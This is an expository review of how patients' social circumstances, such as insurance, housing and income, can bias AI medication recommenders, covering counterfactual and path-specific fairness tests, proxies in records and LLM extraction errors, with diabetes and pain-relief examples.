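# Bias from social determinants of health in medication recommendation systems

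## Medication recommendation systems and the social information in patient records

A medication recommendation system is software that uses a patient's record or a description of the case to propose drugs, doses or changes of treatment. Suppose two 58-year-old men have type 2 diabetes, with the same blood sugar, the same weight and healthy kidneys. Both need a new drug because metformin, the usual first one, no longer controls their blood sugar well enough. One owns his house and has insurance through his employer. The other sleeps in a shelter and has Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The software proposes semaglutide, a newer weekly injection, for the homeowner and glipizide, an old, cheap tablet, for the man in the shelter.

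The shelter or the word "Medicaid" may have changed the drug. If so, the change might help the man, since he has nowhere cold to keep spare injection pens. But glipizide can push blood sugar dangerously low in someone who misses meals, which makes it an odd choice for a person without a kitchen. Or perhaps neither storage nor missed meals played any part, and the software simply reproduced a pattern in which poorer patients got older drugs.

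### Three families of system

Researchers usually treat medication recommendation as a matching problem. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) defines the goal as predicting a set of drugs as close as possible to the set in the patient's record. Models are therefore scored on how closely they match what doctors prescribed, not on whether the patient got better, so a model can score well by reproducing poor prescribing decisions. When past decisions were unequal, the resulting error is called label bias.

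Hospital-trained recommenders learn from past prescriptions in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, administrative data and notes. In a typical specification, described by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Leave No Patient Behind*, the model takes codes for the patient's diseases and procedures, along with a table of harmful drug interactions, and outputs a set of drugs that should match the record while avoiding dangerous pairs. Some of these models also use earlier hospital visits, so they have less information about new patients. As Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RxEval*, the standard set-up pools all the drugs from a hospital stay into one list of therapeutic classes. Furosemide, bumetanide and torsemide, three drugs that make the body shed water, count as a single label, and the dose is omitted. If doctors gave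 poorer patients half the dose, or the less suitable drug within a class, neither the training labels nor the output would show this bias.

Graph models use a network whose points are drugs, diseases, symptoms and sometimes patients. A line between two points records a relation such as "treats" or "interacts with". Given a disease, or a patient with several, the program scores the drugs it could connect to them and returns the most likely ones. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a review of medical knowledge graphs, stresses that the path through the network can serve as an explanation for the recommendation. How much social information such a model can respond to depends on what its builders include. A graph of only drugs and diseases contains no social information about patients. But one system in the review, designed for managing chronic disease, particularly in elderly patients,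 adds medication histories, demographic information, test results and logs of drug use, so a patient's circumstances could affect its recommendations. Graph models also have uses that don't involve individual patients. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2023) lists the search for new uses of old drugs alongside medicine recommendation.

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in words. Here the input is a case written in prose or a record converted to it. Chen and colleagues give their models a profile (age, sex, medical history, allergies, drugs taken at home) and a dated sequence of tests, scans, procedures and earlier orders, and ask them to choose a drug, dose and route from a list of options. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, converted the coded records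 of English patients into chronological text. Their model had to return a yes or no on whether someone should intervene, a probability, the problems it identified with evidence for each, and a proposed remedy. Because an LLM does not need a fixed list of input fields, its input can include a sentence about a shelter as easily as a potassium level. Its answer can concern any drug, dose or piece of advice.

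The families overlap in practice. In *ARMED* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2026), a search program fetches similar past admissions and what doctors prescribed in them, and an LLM then chooses from a fixed set of drug classes. Past prescribing shapes the output of such a system even though the LLM was not trained on those prescriptions.

### Where these systems are in use

The clearest examples of clinical use in 2025 and 2026 involve LLMs. Normand and colleagues describe a "safety net" built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that assisted clinicians but did not prescribe. Researchers integrated it into the record system of 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi and studied it in a trial covering 39,849 visits.

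Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, describes the company's technology as based on a large language model, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive substances, or altering a treatment plan, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every request in the first phase. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, according to Perrone's (2026) Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*.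 The company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, though 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked in March for a halt.

A renewal service has fewer opportunities for social bias than a system that chooses drugs, because it only handles prescriptions a clinician has already written. It could still treat patients differently in which prescriptions it renews and which it refers to a doctor. It is also not obvious what information such a system should have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing EHR.

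Hospital-trained recommenders and graph models are still mostly a research subject. Zhao and colleagues and Chung and colleagues test their systems on stored records, so no patient receives the recommended drug. The English study by Normand and colleagues was also retrospective, and it cites a systematic review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. Such counts do not include doctors who enter a case into a general chatbot on their own initiative.

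### Social determinants of health in the record

Social determinants of health (SDOH) are living and working conditions that affect health, such as income, housing, education, insurance and social support. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) uses a US government scheme that divides them into five domains: economic stability, education, health care, the neighborhood and built environment, and the social and community context. It also separates facts about a person, such as income or schooling, from facts about a place, such as the local unemployment rate. Hospitals often lack the personal facts, but anyone with a patient's address can look up the local ones.

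Some of this information is in coded fields. The US version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes, groups problems with housing and economic circumstances under Z59. *SynthEHR-Eviction* (2025) places eviction in this group. Because these codes belong to the same system as those for diabetes or pneumonia, a recommender that uses only diagnoses can still receive information about homelessness. Yang and colleagues note that providers have not used these codes widely. A missing code is therefore poor evidence that a patient has a home.

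Administrative entries are another source of social information. The admissions table in MIMIC, a research database, has columns for insurance, language, marital status and race, and the entries can change from one hospital stay to the next. None of these columns records income, but a model can often infer low income from the insurance column because Medicaid is mainly for people with little money. A recorded item that lets a model infer a social fact it wasn't given is called a proxy. The wording of a clinician's note can also be a proxy.

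The fullest account of a patient's social circumstances is usually in free text. *SynthEHR-Eviction* drew on more than 30,000 hospital discharge notes and found most descriptions of housing and finances in a section headed "social history". Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, converted 300,720 discharge summaries into 16 sections, which include allergies, past medical history and discharge instructions but not social history. A recommender built on that dataset would have no record that a patient lives in a shelter unless the doctor mentioned it in another section, such as the narrative of the hospital stay.

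Some clinics also ask patients directly, with questionnaires on food, housing and transport. *Realizing the potential of social determinants data in EHR systems* (Li, Mowery and colleagues, 2024), a review of 324 articles, found that most clinics had written their own questionnaires, which makes the answers hard to compare between hospitals. It also reports that clinicians commonly discuss social circumstances with patients but rarely enter them in structured fields. The software may therefore have an insurance type and zip code for nearly every patient, but a detailed description of social circumstances for very few.

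### Race, sex and age

Race, sex and age are not social determinants in the sense used here, because they describe the person rather than the person's circumstances. Circumstances can change. The man in the shelter could have an apartment next month, but he would still be 58. Age and sex also have direct clinical uses, since kidneys clear drugs more slowly in old age and some drugs harm a fetus. A recommendation that changes with age is therefore often correct, while one that changes with insurance type needs more explanation.

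Studies often mix demographic characteristics with social determinants, partly because researchers can usually get data on race but seldom on income. Yang and colleagues observe that race and gender are sometimes used as proxies for socioeconomic status or health behavior. Terminology also blurs the distinction. *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (2020) lists race, gender identity and country of origin alongside employment, insurance and living status. The two categories are also related, because discrimination affects where people live and what they earn, so a study of one that ignores the other will miss something. But researchers cannot tell from a gap between Black and White patients alone whether a model responded to race, Medicaid coverage or neighborhood, and the remedy may depend on which it was.

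### Two meanings of leakage

From here on, leakage means a change in recommended drugs caused by social information without a clinical or practical reason that serves the patient. Researchers can look for it with a counterfactual test, in which they submit the same case twice with only a social detail changed and compare the recommendations. If the system recommends semaglutide for the man in the shelter only when his record is changed to list a house and an employer's insurance, those details caused the change.

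That alone does not make it leakage. A good doctor would also avoid a drug the patient cannot store or pay for, because doing so serves him. Saving his insurer money at the expense of his health does not serve him. Deciding which reasons are acceptable is harder than running the test, and reasonable clinicians will disagree about some of them.

In machine learning, "data leakage" means training or testing a model on information that would not be available when it makes a prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, illustrate it with a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. A model given the final list of diagnosis codes can easily "predict" the death, but on the first day the only entry was the pain. Notes written later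 and test results not yet reported cause the same problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking for it by freezing the record as it stood when someone would have asked for the prediction.

Insurance type passes that check because the front desk has it on arrival, but it can still change a prescription for no good reason. Diagnosis codes can have the opposite problem. Recommenders trained on hospital data commonly predict the drugs of a stay from the diagnosis codes of the same stay. In MIMIC, professionals assign those codes after discharge by reviewing the notes, so using them this way is data leakage by the standard of Ramadan and colleagues, whether or not any social information is involved.

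### MIMIC and the odds ratio

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a series of public databases of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Researchers train most of their medication recommenders on it. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays. The patients came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. They are sick and take many drugs; in the portion that Chung and colleagues use, the average admission has 12.8 diagnoses and 12.4 classes of drug.

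MIMIC's records come from one hospital, whose prescribing habits are a narrow basis for general advice. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, argues that MIMIC suits only a limited set of purposes and that researchers may stretch it to others because few datasets of similar size exist. A more specific problem for social bias is that MIMIC has no structured table of the drugs a patient takes home, which Schwethelm and colleagues note are recorded only in the notes. The prescription tables used to train recommenders mostly cover treatment in the hospital, where nurses bring the tablets and the ward has a refrigerator. Many of the practical reasons for fitting a drug to a patient's home life do not apply there, so there are few good reasons for a model trained on these tables to vary its recommendations by housing.

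Many of the studies report their comparisons as an odds ratio (OR), the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in a comparison group. If software proposes the newer diabetes drug for 60 of 100 privately insured patients and 50 of 100 Medicaid patients, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for private insurance and 50 to 50, or 1, for Medicaid. Dividing 1 by 1.5 gives an OR of about 0.67 for Medicaid compared with private insurance. Using Medicaid as the comparison group instead gives an OR of 1.5. An OR of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

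An OR of 0.67 here means that a sixth fewer Medicaid patients got the drug, 50 instead of 60, though it is easily misread as a third fewer. The OR differs more from the ratio of the two shares when the outcome is common. If 80 Medicaid patients out of 100 got the drug instead of 90, the OR would be 0.44, although only a ninth fewer got it. When the outcome is rare, such as 1 patient instead of 2, the two ratios nearly agree. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval with the OR, and if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

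## When a patient's circumstances should change a prescription

Clinical guidelines advise considering a patient's circumstances when choosing treatment. The American Diabetes Association's *Improving Care and Promoting Health in Populations* (2025), part of its yearly standards for diabetes care, recommends that clinicians ask about food, housing, money, insurance and social support "to inform treatment decisions". So when a counterfactual test shows that a social detail changed the recommended drug, the researcher still has to determine whether the change was appropriate.

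A social fact about a patient justifies changing a recommendation if it creates a problem for that patient, either in their disease or in getting and taking the drug, and if the new recommendation deals with that problem without unacceptable harm to their health. A tendency among poor patients in general does not justify a change, because this patient may not share it.

### Storage, cost and daily routine

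Insulin is normally refrigerated, so it seems a poor choice for someone without a home. *Using Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Decision Support to Provide Social Risk–Informed Care* (Gold, Sheppler and colleagues, 2021) gives avoiding refrigerated drugs as an example of adapting care for homeless patients. Healio (2018) quotes a clinician who avoids insulin for homeless patients with type 2 diabetes and accepts that this sometimes means "less-than-optimal therapy".

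A patient without a refrigerator can often still use insulin if they collect a few weeks' supply at a time and keep it out of the sun. *EADSG Guidelines*, from the East Africa Diabetes Study Group, cites manufacturers' storage limits of 28 days at 30 °C and 45 days at 25 °C. *Heat-stability study of various insulin types in tropical temperature conditions* found that insulin kept its structure and its effect through four weeks of fluctuating heat. Access to a refrigerator doesn't guarantee suitable storage, since Pathway's *Top tips for improving diabetes care* (2024), a UK guide for hostel workers, warns against keeping insulin in shared ones.

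Whether a patient without a refrigerator should be prescribed insulin depends on the type of diabetes. People with type 1 cannot live without insulin, so the system should recommend a different way of supplying it rather than drop it. In type 2 there are usually other drugs, and avoiding insulin may be sensible.

Cost is a simpler problem, because a drug can't help a patient who can't afford it. In a 2021 survey that the American Diabetes Association cites, 18.6% of US adults with type 1 diabetes and 15.8% of those with insulin-treated type 2 said they had skipped, reduced or delayed insulin to save money. *Barriers and facilitators of self‐management of diabetes amongst people experiencing socioeconomic deprivation*, a review of interview studies, describes a homeless patient in Canada who had to choose between buying food and buying a week's drugs for $97.14. A cheaper drug might well help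 this patient more than a better one the patient can't afford.

Unstable housing also affects when people eat. Missed meals are dangerous for patients taking insulin or sulfonylureas such as glipizide. Someone who depends on a soup kitchen can't reliably match injections to three meals a day, so a doctor might choose a once-daily insulin or a drug that rarely causes low blood sugar. Gold and colleagues mention adjusting insulin doses to the monthly schedule of food benefits.

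By contrast, a patient's poverty should not affect the pain relief he gets in an emergency department. Suppose a man arrives with a broken leg, and the software proposes morphine if he has private insurance but only acetaminophen if he is poor. His fracture hurts just as much either way, and a nurse gives him the drug on the spot, so he has nothing to store and no pharmacy to visit. A previous overdose in his own record would be a clinical reason for caution, but his income is not, even if addiction is more common among poor patients. If he lives in a shelter, the risk that someone will steal his tablets might justify discharging him with fewer of them or with a lockable box, but not leaving him in pain in the hospital.

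### Causal paths from a social fact to a drug

Take a man with type 2 diabetes and no health insurance. His lack of insurance could change the recommended drug in at least three ways:

- Disease risk: no insurance → years without check-ups → damaged kidneys → a drug that is safe for damaged kidneys
- Access: no insurance → full price at the pharmacy → a drug he can afford
- Stereotype: no insurance → an assumption that he won't follow treatment → a simpler or weaker drug

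A system should account for kidney damage, whatever the cause. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a similar path in which minority patients faced a higher risk of death because they had worse chronic health, more severe illness and more urgent admissions. But once the kidney test is in the record, the insurance entry adds no information about the kidneys, so the model should use the test.

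The difference in risk also has to be real, because a group characteristic can be mistaken for a clinical fact for a long time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* that a standard equation for kidney function included race, which led doctors to overestimate the kidney function of Black patients.

The access path depends on information that records seldom contain. Insurance type is only a rough guide to what a patient will pay. According to the American Diabetes Association, 28% of people with employer coverage in 2021 had high-deductible plans, under which the patient pays a large amount before the insurer contributes. Some manufacturers have cut the price of insulin to $35 a month in certain circumstances. An insured homeowner may therefore pay more than an uninsured patient who found a discount. Patients rarely volunteer this information.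 Among people with chronic illnesses who skipped drugs because of cost, two-thirds never told their doctor. The association wants clinicians to screen everyone with diabetes for financial hardship, including those whose records suggest they are well off.

A doctor who relies on a stereotype guesses whether a patient can afford a drug instead of asking. In the 2021 survey, roughly one insulin user in six had rationed insulin, so a doctor who expected any given patient to do so would usually be wrong. The rate is probably higher among uninsured people, but asking takes only a minute. Researchers have difficulty telling stereotyping apart from a response to a patient's actual access to drugs, because both often lead to the same cheap drug.

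### Counterfactual fairness and its path-specific form

Computer scientists have tried to define which of these influences a fair system may have. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the condition as

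E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

Here D is the decision, X is the information about the person, and D(a′) is the decision in a world where the protected attribute had the value a′. E is the average over people with the same X. The condition covers both direct and indirect effects. In their college admissions example, race can affect schooling, schooling affects test scores, and scores affect admission, so a college could violate the condition without looking at an applicant's race.

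In a counterfactual test, a researcher changes "uninsured" to "employer insurance" and leaves the kidney results alone, but in the world that Kusner and colleagues imagine, the man would have had insurance for years and his kidneys might be healthy. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a partial solution for race, which is to change only what the decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

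A counterfactual test changes the insurance entry in a patient's record and keeps the patient's test results fixed. If the recommended drug changes, the change can't be a response to measured disease. It could reflect the patient's access to medication or a stereotype, and the counterfactual test alone can't distinguish between them.

Full counterfactual fairness would block all three paths, including the useful ones. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, propose blocking only the unfair ones. Their example is Berkeley's graduate school, which rejected women more often than men because more women applied to departments with low admission rates. They regard the effect of sex through choice of department as fair, so their definition permits it but blocks any direct effect of sex on the decision. For the uninsured man, the natural choice is to permit the paths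 through disease risk and access and to block the path through stereotype.

To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose a recommender scores each drug, and a lack of insurance lowers the score of a newer diabetes drug by 0.35. Price accounts for 0.15 of this. Another 0.10 comes directly from the insurance entry, for no clinical or practical reason. The remaining 0.10 comes through the notes, because clinicians more readily describe uninsured patients as "noncompliant". This raises a noncompliance rating by 0.5 on average, and each point lowers the drug's score by 0.2. Blocking the two unfair paths adds 0.20 back to the score and leaves the 0.15 reduction for price.

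Deleting the noncompliance rating would also remove true information. Chiappa and Gillam subtract only the part that the sensitive attribute explains. If that part were 0.5 of a patient's 0.8 rating, 0.3 would remain, so the model could still respond if he had stopped taking his tablets.

The 0.5 is the weak point. Some uninsured patients do miss doses because they can't pay, and that part of the rating belongs to the access path. Someone has to decide how to divide the rating, usually without data on what patients can afford. Chiappa and Gillam acknowledge that simple methods cannot compute the effect along a path when a common cause is missing from the data.

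Blocking paths can also make predictions and decisions worse. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* notes that constraining paths through education or occupation makes a model less accurate, because those facts help it predict. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal fairness rules almost always produce policies that everyone in a broad class of stakeholders would reject in favor of some unconstrained alternative. In their admissions example, the college ends up with fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. Under one prominent definition, it must admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

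Their model distributes a limited number of places. Most prescribing doesn't work that way, so the proof doesn't transfer directly to drugs. The warning is still relevant, because a recommender could satisfy a rule of equal treatment by recommending the old, cheap drug to everyone.

### A cheaper diabetes drug for an uninsured patient

Suppose the uninsured man is 58, metformin no longer controls his blood sugar, and the software recommends glipizide. When a researcher changes his insurance entry to an employer's plan, the software recommends semaglutide instead. I.M. Matters' *Factoring drug costs into diabetes decisions* (2022) cites a 2020 analysis that put the annual list price of newer diabetes drugs at $5,202 to $11,225, compared with about $250 for sulfonylureas such as glipizide.

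One view is that the recommendation should not vary at all. Which drug works best depends on the man's body, and its price is a separate problem that a pharmacist, a social worker or a discount program may solve, but only if they know which drug he should have. If the software substitutes glipizide without telling the doctor, the doctor sees a reasonable prescription and has no reason to look for help paying for the better drug. The rule is also easy to enforce, because any difference between the recommendations for paired records is a failure.

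But if nobody addresses the price, the man gets a prescription he can't afford to fill. I.M. Matters reports that doctors typically don't know what patients will have to pay and that patients are reluctant to discuss it, so his doctor may not find out until his blood sugar rises. The rule works much better if, for every patient, the software recommends the medically best drug and lists cheaper alternatives alongside it.

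Those who want treatment to vary with need can cite official guidance. The American Diabetes Association recommends that clinicians consider cheaper drugs, including sulfonylureas, for adults with "cost-related barriers", and weigh the savings against the risks of low blood sugar, weight gain, and heart and kidney problems (reproduced in Epocrates, 2023). The association grades this recommendation E, which means it is based on expert opinion rather than trial evidence.

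Gold and colleagues call this kind of adjustment "social risk–informed care", as distinct from "social risk–targeted care", which tries to fix the circumstances themselves, for example by connecting a hungry patient with a food program. Earlier research they cite found that clinicians made social risk–informed adjustments only 15% to 22% of the time. Their team built software to prompt these adjustments for diabetes and high blood pressure. *Social risk-informed decision support and blood pressure control*, by McGrath, Gold and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of the software. Six clinics used it and 44 served as controls for 12 months, according to *Integrating social risk alerts into primary care workflows*, a summary that says the alerts "may improve" blood pressure control.

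This result modestly supports using social information, and more weakly supports changing drugs because of it. Gold told OCHIN (2026), the clinic network where the trial took place, that asking patients about their circumstances can improve chronic disease management, but that staff did not always document the adjustments they made. The benefit may have come from better conversations rather than different prescriptions.

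Even on this view, the software's choice of glipizide is not yet justified. The guidance applies to people with a cost barrier, and being uninsured only suggests that the man has one. The right drug also depends on his other illnesses. *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a Montana health department newsletter on the association's 2026 standards, explains that people with type 2 diabetes who have heart disease, heart failure or kidney disease, or a high risk of them, should get a drug with proven benefits for the heart and kidneys, whatever their blood sugar level. If he has had a heart attack, glipizide would not give him that protection, and someone should look hard for a way to pay for a drug that does before prescribing it.

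A third view is that the argument so far has been too narrow, because fairness research mostly looks for discrimination by race, sex and similar attributes. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should measure structural injustice, in which institutions, policies and places compound past injustice even after attitudes have improved. The paper defines a social determinant more narrowly than medicine usually does, as a condition that people share because they live in the same place or under the same institution. By that definition, an area's school funding is a social determinant, but this man's lack of insurance would not be. His state's Medicaid eligibility rules presumably would be.

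Tang and colleagues draw their medical evidence from about 54,000 breast screening records at OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system. White women in its poorer areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in its richer areas, even though the same guideline applied to both. An audit by race and sex would have missed this gap. They also reject the argument that path-specific methods already include social conditions. Those methods usually start from a person's race or sex, and imagining a patient of another race does not show what would happen if the patient's neighborhood got a clinic.

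They suggest a check called Social Determinant Parity, which compares a system's predictions or outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation. For diabetes drugs, it would show how often the software recommends glipizide in poor and rich areas. It would not show what a doctor should prescribe to a particular patient. A higher rate of glipizide recommendations in poor areas might also mean that the software was taking into account what patients there can afford.

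But the check could reveal a pattern that paired records do not. Many substitutions, each sensible for the individual patient, can together leave poor people across a county on the older drug. The remedy then lies mostly outside the software, in coverage and prices. *Diabetes care for people experiencing homelessness in the UK* supports this emphasis, at least as a matter of professional opinion. The 104 frontline staff it surveyed attributed poor results mainly to fixable failures in how services work.

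On any of these views, the system should tell the doctor when cost has changed its recommendation. Before proposing glipizide, it should ask what the man can pay each month, whether he eats regularly, and whether anyone has checked if he qualifies for Medicaid or a discount. If the record doesn't cover his heart and kidneys, it should ask about those too. If it then proposes glipizide, it should name semaglutide as the drug it would otherwise have proposed and give the price it used, with its date. It should also explain the disadvantages of glipizide, so that the man can decide whether the saving is worth it.

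### Justified, unjustified and undetermined changes

When a social detail changes the recommended drug, the change falls into one of these classes:

- Justified: the record or the patient's own answers establish a problem with disease risk or with getting, storing or taking the drug. The new recommendation deals with it, and no available option would do so at a lower cost to the patient's health.
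- Unjustified: no such problem could explain the change, the facts of the case rule it out, or the new drug fails to solve it or is worse for the patient than another available option. This is leakage.
- Undetermined: such a problem is plausible, but nobody has established whether this patient has it.

The rule's result for the uninsured man, for whom the software proposes glipizide, changes with the facts. At 2020 list prices, glipizide's class costs about $21 a month and pioglitazone's, another older class, costs about $30.

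| What the software has been told | Class of the change to glipizide |
|---|---|
| Only that he is uninsured | Undetermined |
| He can pay $25 a month, qualifies for no assistance, eats regularly, and has healthy kidneys and no heart disease | Justified |
| He can pay $35 a month, often misses meals, and has no medical reason to avoid pioglitazone, which rarely causes low blood sugar | Unjustified |
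| A discount program would supply semaglutide at a price he can pay | Unjustified |
| He has savings and can afford either drug | Unjustified |

The last row suggests a way to resolve many undetermined cases. A researcher can state in both versions of the record that the patient can afford any drug, then rerun the test. If the software still proposes glipizide only for the uninsured version, affordability does not justify the difference. This test provides better evidence than the software's explanation, which may sound sensible without describing what caused the difference.

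Recommendations for paired records can also match when they should differ. If a patient has said that he can't pay for semaglutide and the software proposes it anyway, with no plan for the cost, a counterfactual test that changes only his insurance may find no difference. This is poor advice but not leakage, so researchers need to count it separately.

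## How social information and past prescribing disparities reach the model

A recommender can treat an uninsured patient differently only if something in its input distinguishes him from insured patients. It will tend to do so if it learned from the prescriptions of doctors who treated such patients differently. Hospital records often meet both conditions. They record little about money or housing directly, but they include many details from which a model can infer both, along with prescriptions that varied with income, neighborhood and race.

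### Who gets asked about money and housing

US hospitals have added questions about social needs to their record software, but most patients have no answers on file. *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 million adults in Epic Cosmos, a database that pools records from hospitals using Epic's software. Between 11.2% and 31.5% of patients had an answer, depending on the question and the patient's racial or ethnic group. For example, about 21% of White patients and 16% of Asian patients had an answer about homelessness. Diagnosis codes for social needs are much rarer, and only 2.7% of patients had one in 2021 in a study of 12 US health systems that Kukhareva and colleagues cite.

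Which patients have social information in their records depends partly on whom staff choose to ask. Powers, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Redundancy and Biases in EHR Social Determinants of Health Data Screening*, studied 1.8 million adult patients of UNC Health in North Carolina from 2018 to 2022, when clinics generally had to ask each patient only one social question a year. Only 13.6% of the patients had any record of being asked about paying for basics. At clinics that did ask, staff were more likely to ask Black patients than White patients about money and transport, and less likely to ask Asian patients about money or food.

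Asking some groups about hardship more often than others can mislead a model. If hardship were equally common in two groups but one was asked twice as often, hardship would look twice as common in that group. *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes* reports more diagnosis codes for social needs among non-White and Hispanic patients, but could not determine whether these patients had greater needs or their needs were more readily recorded.

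For *Potential for Bias in Social Needs Data Collection and Screening Activities*, Vest, Harle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients and 20 health care professionals in Indiana and Florida. One physician reported skipping the social needs questions when a man and his wife arrive well dressed. Another thought that clinics were leaving out patients who don't speak English. Patients also hold back, because they are embarrassed or can't see how a doctor could help with a utility bill. Forty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, but they suggest why a blank field is hard to interpret, since the patient may have no problem, may not have been asked, or may have preferred not to say.

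MIMIC is also missing some social codes. For *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (2026), Khan, Landes and colleagues reread the notes of 139 admissions and added social codes that the hospital had missed. One patient had a code for homelessness but none for unemployment, although a note described him as unemployed and living on disability benefits. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini assigned codes from the notes, its full set of codes matched the hospital's original set in 48.9% of admissions and the corrected set in 72.2%. Khan and colleagues chose the admissions to cover varied kinds of documentation, and one person did the relabeling, so the difference is not an estimate of how often codes are missing across the database.

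Even a correct code can omit information a prescriber needs. Khan and colleagues instructed their models to use the code for inadequate resources only for people who have housing, so a homeless patient who can't afford his drugs gets only the homelessness code. A recommender that uses only the codes would have no record that he can't pay, which is often more relevant to the choice of drug than his homelessness.

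### Errors in extracting social history

Clinicians' notes hold much of the missing information, and hospitals can use an LLM to extract it into structured fields. The extraction can introduce errors of its own. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave several open models the social history sections of MIMIC notes and asked whether each patient used drugs currently, had used them in the past, or had no known use. (Researchers in this field usually count substance use as a social determinant, though it is a behavior and not a living condition.)

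Without being given examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B labeled many patients with no documented drug use as current or past users. This false positive rate was 66.2% when the note documented drinking and 28.8% when it did not. Smoking had a similar effect, with rates of 61.1% and 29.8%.

Sakib and colleagues then deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the model again. The rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, which confirms that the mentions caused some of the errors. But the rate was still far above that for people who didn't drink, so other features of drinkers' notes must also have caused errors.

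Among drinkers, the same model falsely labeled 71.2% of men (74 of 104) and 53.7% of women (22 of 41), though the sample is small for a firm conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen 72B, given three worked examples, erred more often for women who drank (68.3%) than for men who drank (60.6%). The evidence that models' error rates differ by sex is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rates are always higher for men.

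Asking Llama to reason step by step cut its false positive rate for drug use among drinkers to 33.8%, and warning it not to assume drug use cut the rate to 40.7%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In the test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-5-mini found 95% of homelessness cases and made no false positives. Homelessness is easier to detect, though, because notes usually state it in the same few words. The model found only one of the four cases of emotional abuse.

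Such an error could change the prescription for, say, a man recovering from surgery on a broken ankle. His note records that he drinks at weekends and lives with his sister, and contains nothing about drugs, but an extraction program enters "current drug use" in his record. A recommender that uses this field lowers its score for oxycodone, an opioid, and recommends acetaminophen alone. The recommendation seems cautious and clinically justified, so his doctor follows it, and the man spends the week in avoidable pain.

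Ordinary checks could easily miss this kind of error. A counterfactual test that changed the man's housing or insurance would leave the false entry in both versions of his record, so the two recommendations would match. To find the error, someone would have to compare the field with the original note. No study here followed an extraction error to a real prescription, so how often that happens is unknown.

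### What remains after a field is deleted

A model can still use other inputs that vary with insurance, race and housing, even if those fields are deleted as a precaution.

A patient's address can bring racial and socioeconomic information into a model. Kukhareva and colleagues found that the Social Vulnerability Index, a US government measure of how disadvantaged an area is, was available for about 99% of patients in most groups, because software can calculate it from a zip code. They mention it as an imperfect substitute for missing personal answers. About 48% of Black patients lived in areas in the most vulnerable quarter for socioeconomic status, compared with 19% of White patients. One of the index's four components measures the share of residents from racial and ethnic minorities, so a developer who deletes race and adds the index puts some racial information back. The index is also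 a weak guide to an individual's circumstances, since people can be better or worse off than their neighbors.

Removing clues to a patient's race from clinical notes is harder than removing an address from the record. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Write It Like You See It*, using nursing notes from 28,032 patients at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data and 29,807 patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. They kept only patients who described themselves as Black or White, and removed words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the Columbia notes they also removed neighborhoods, area codes and the names of certain hospitals. They then trained models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

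The best model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York ones. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen White one, so guessing would score 0.5. The result held among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions, and in different hospital units.

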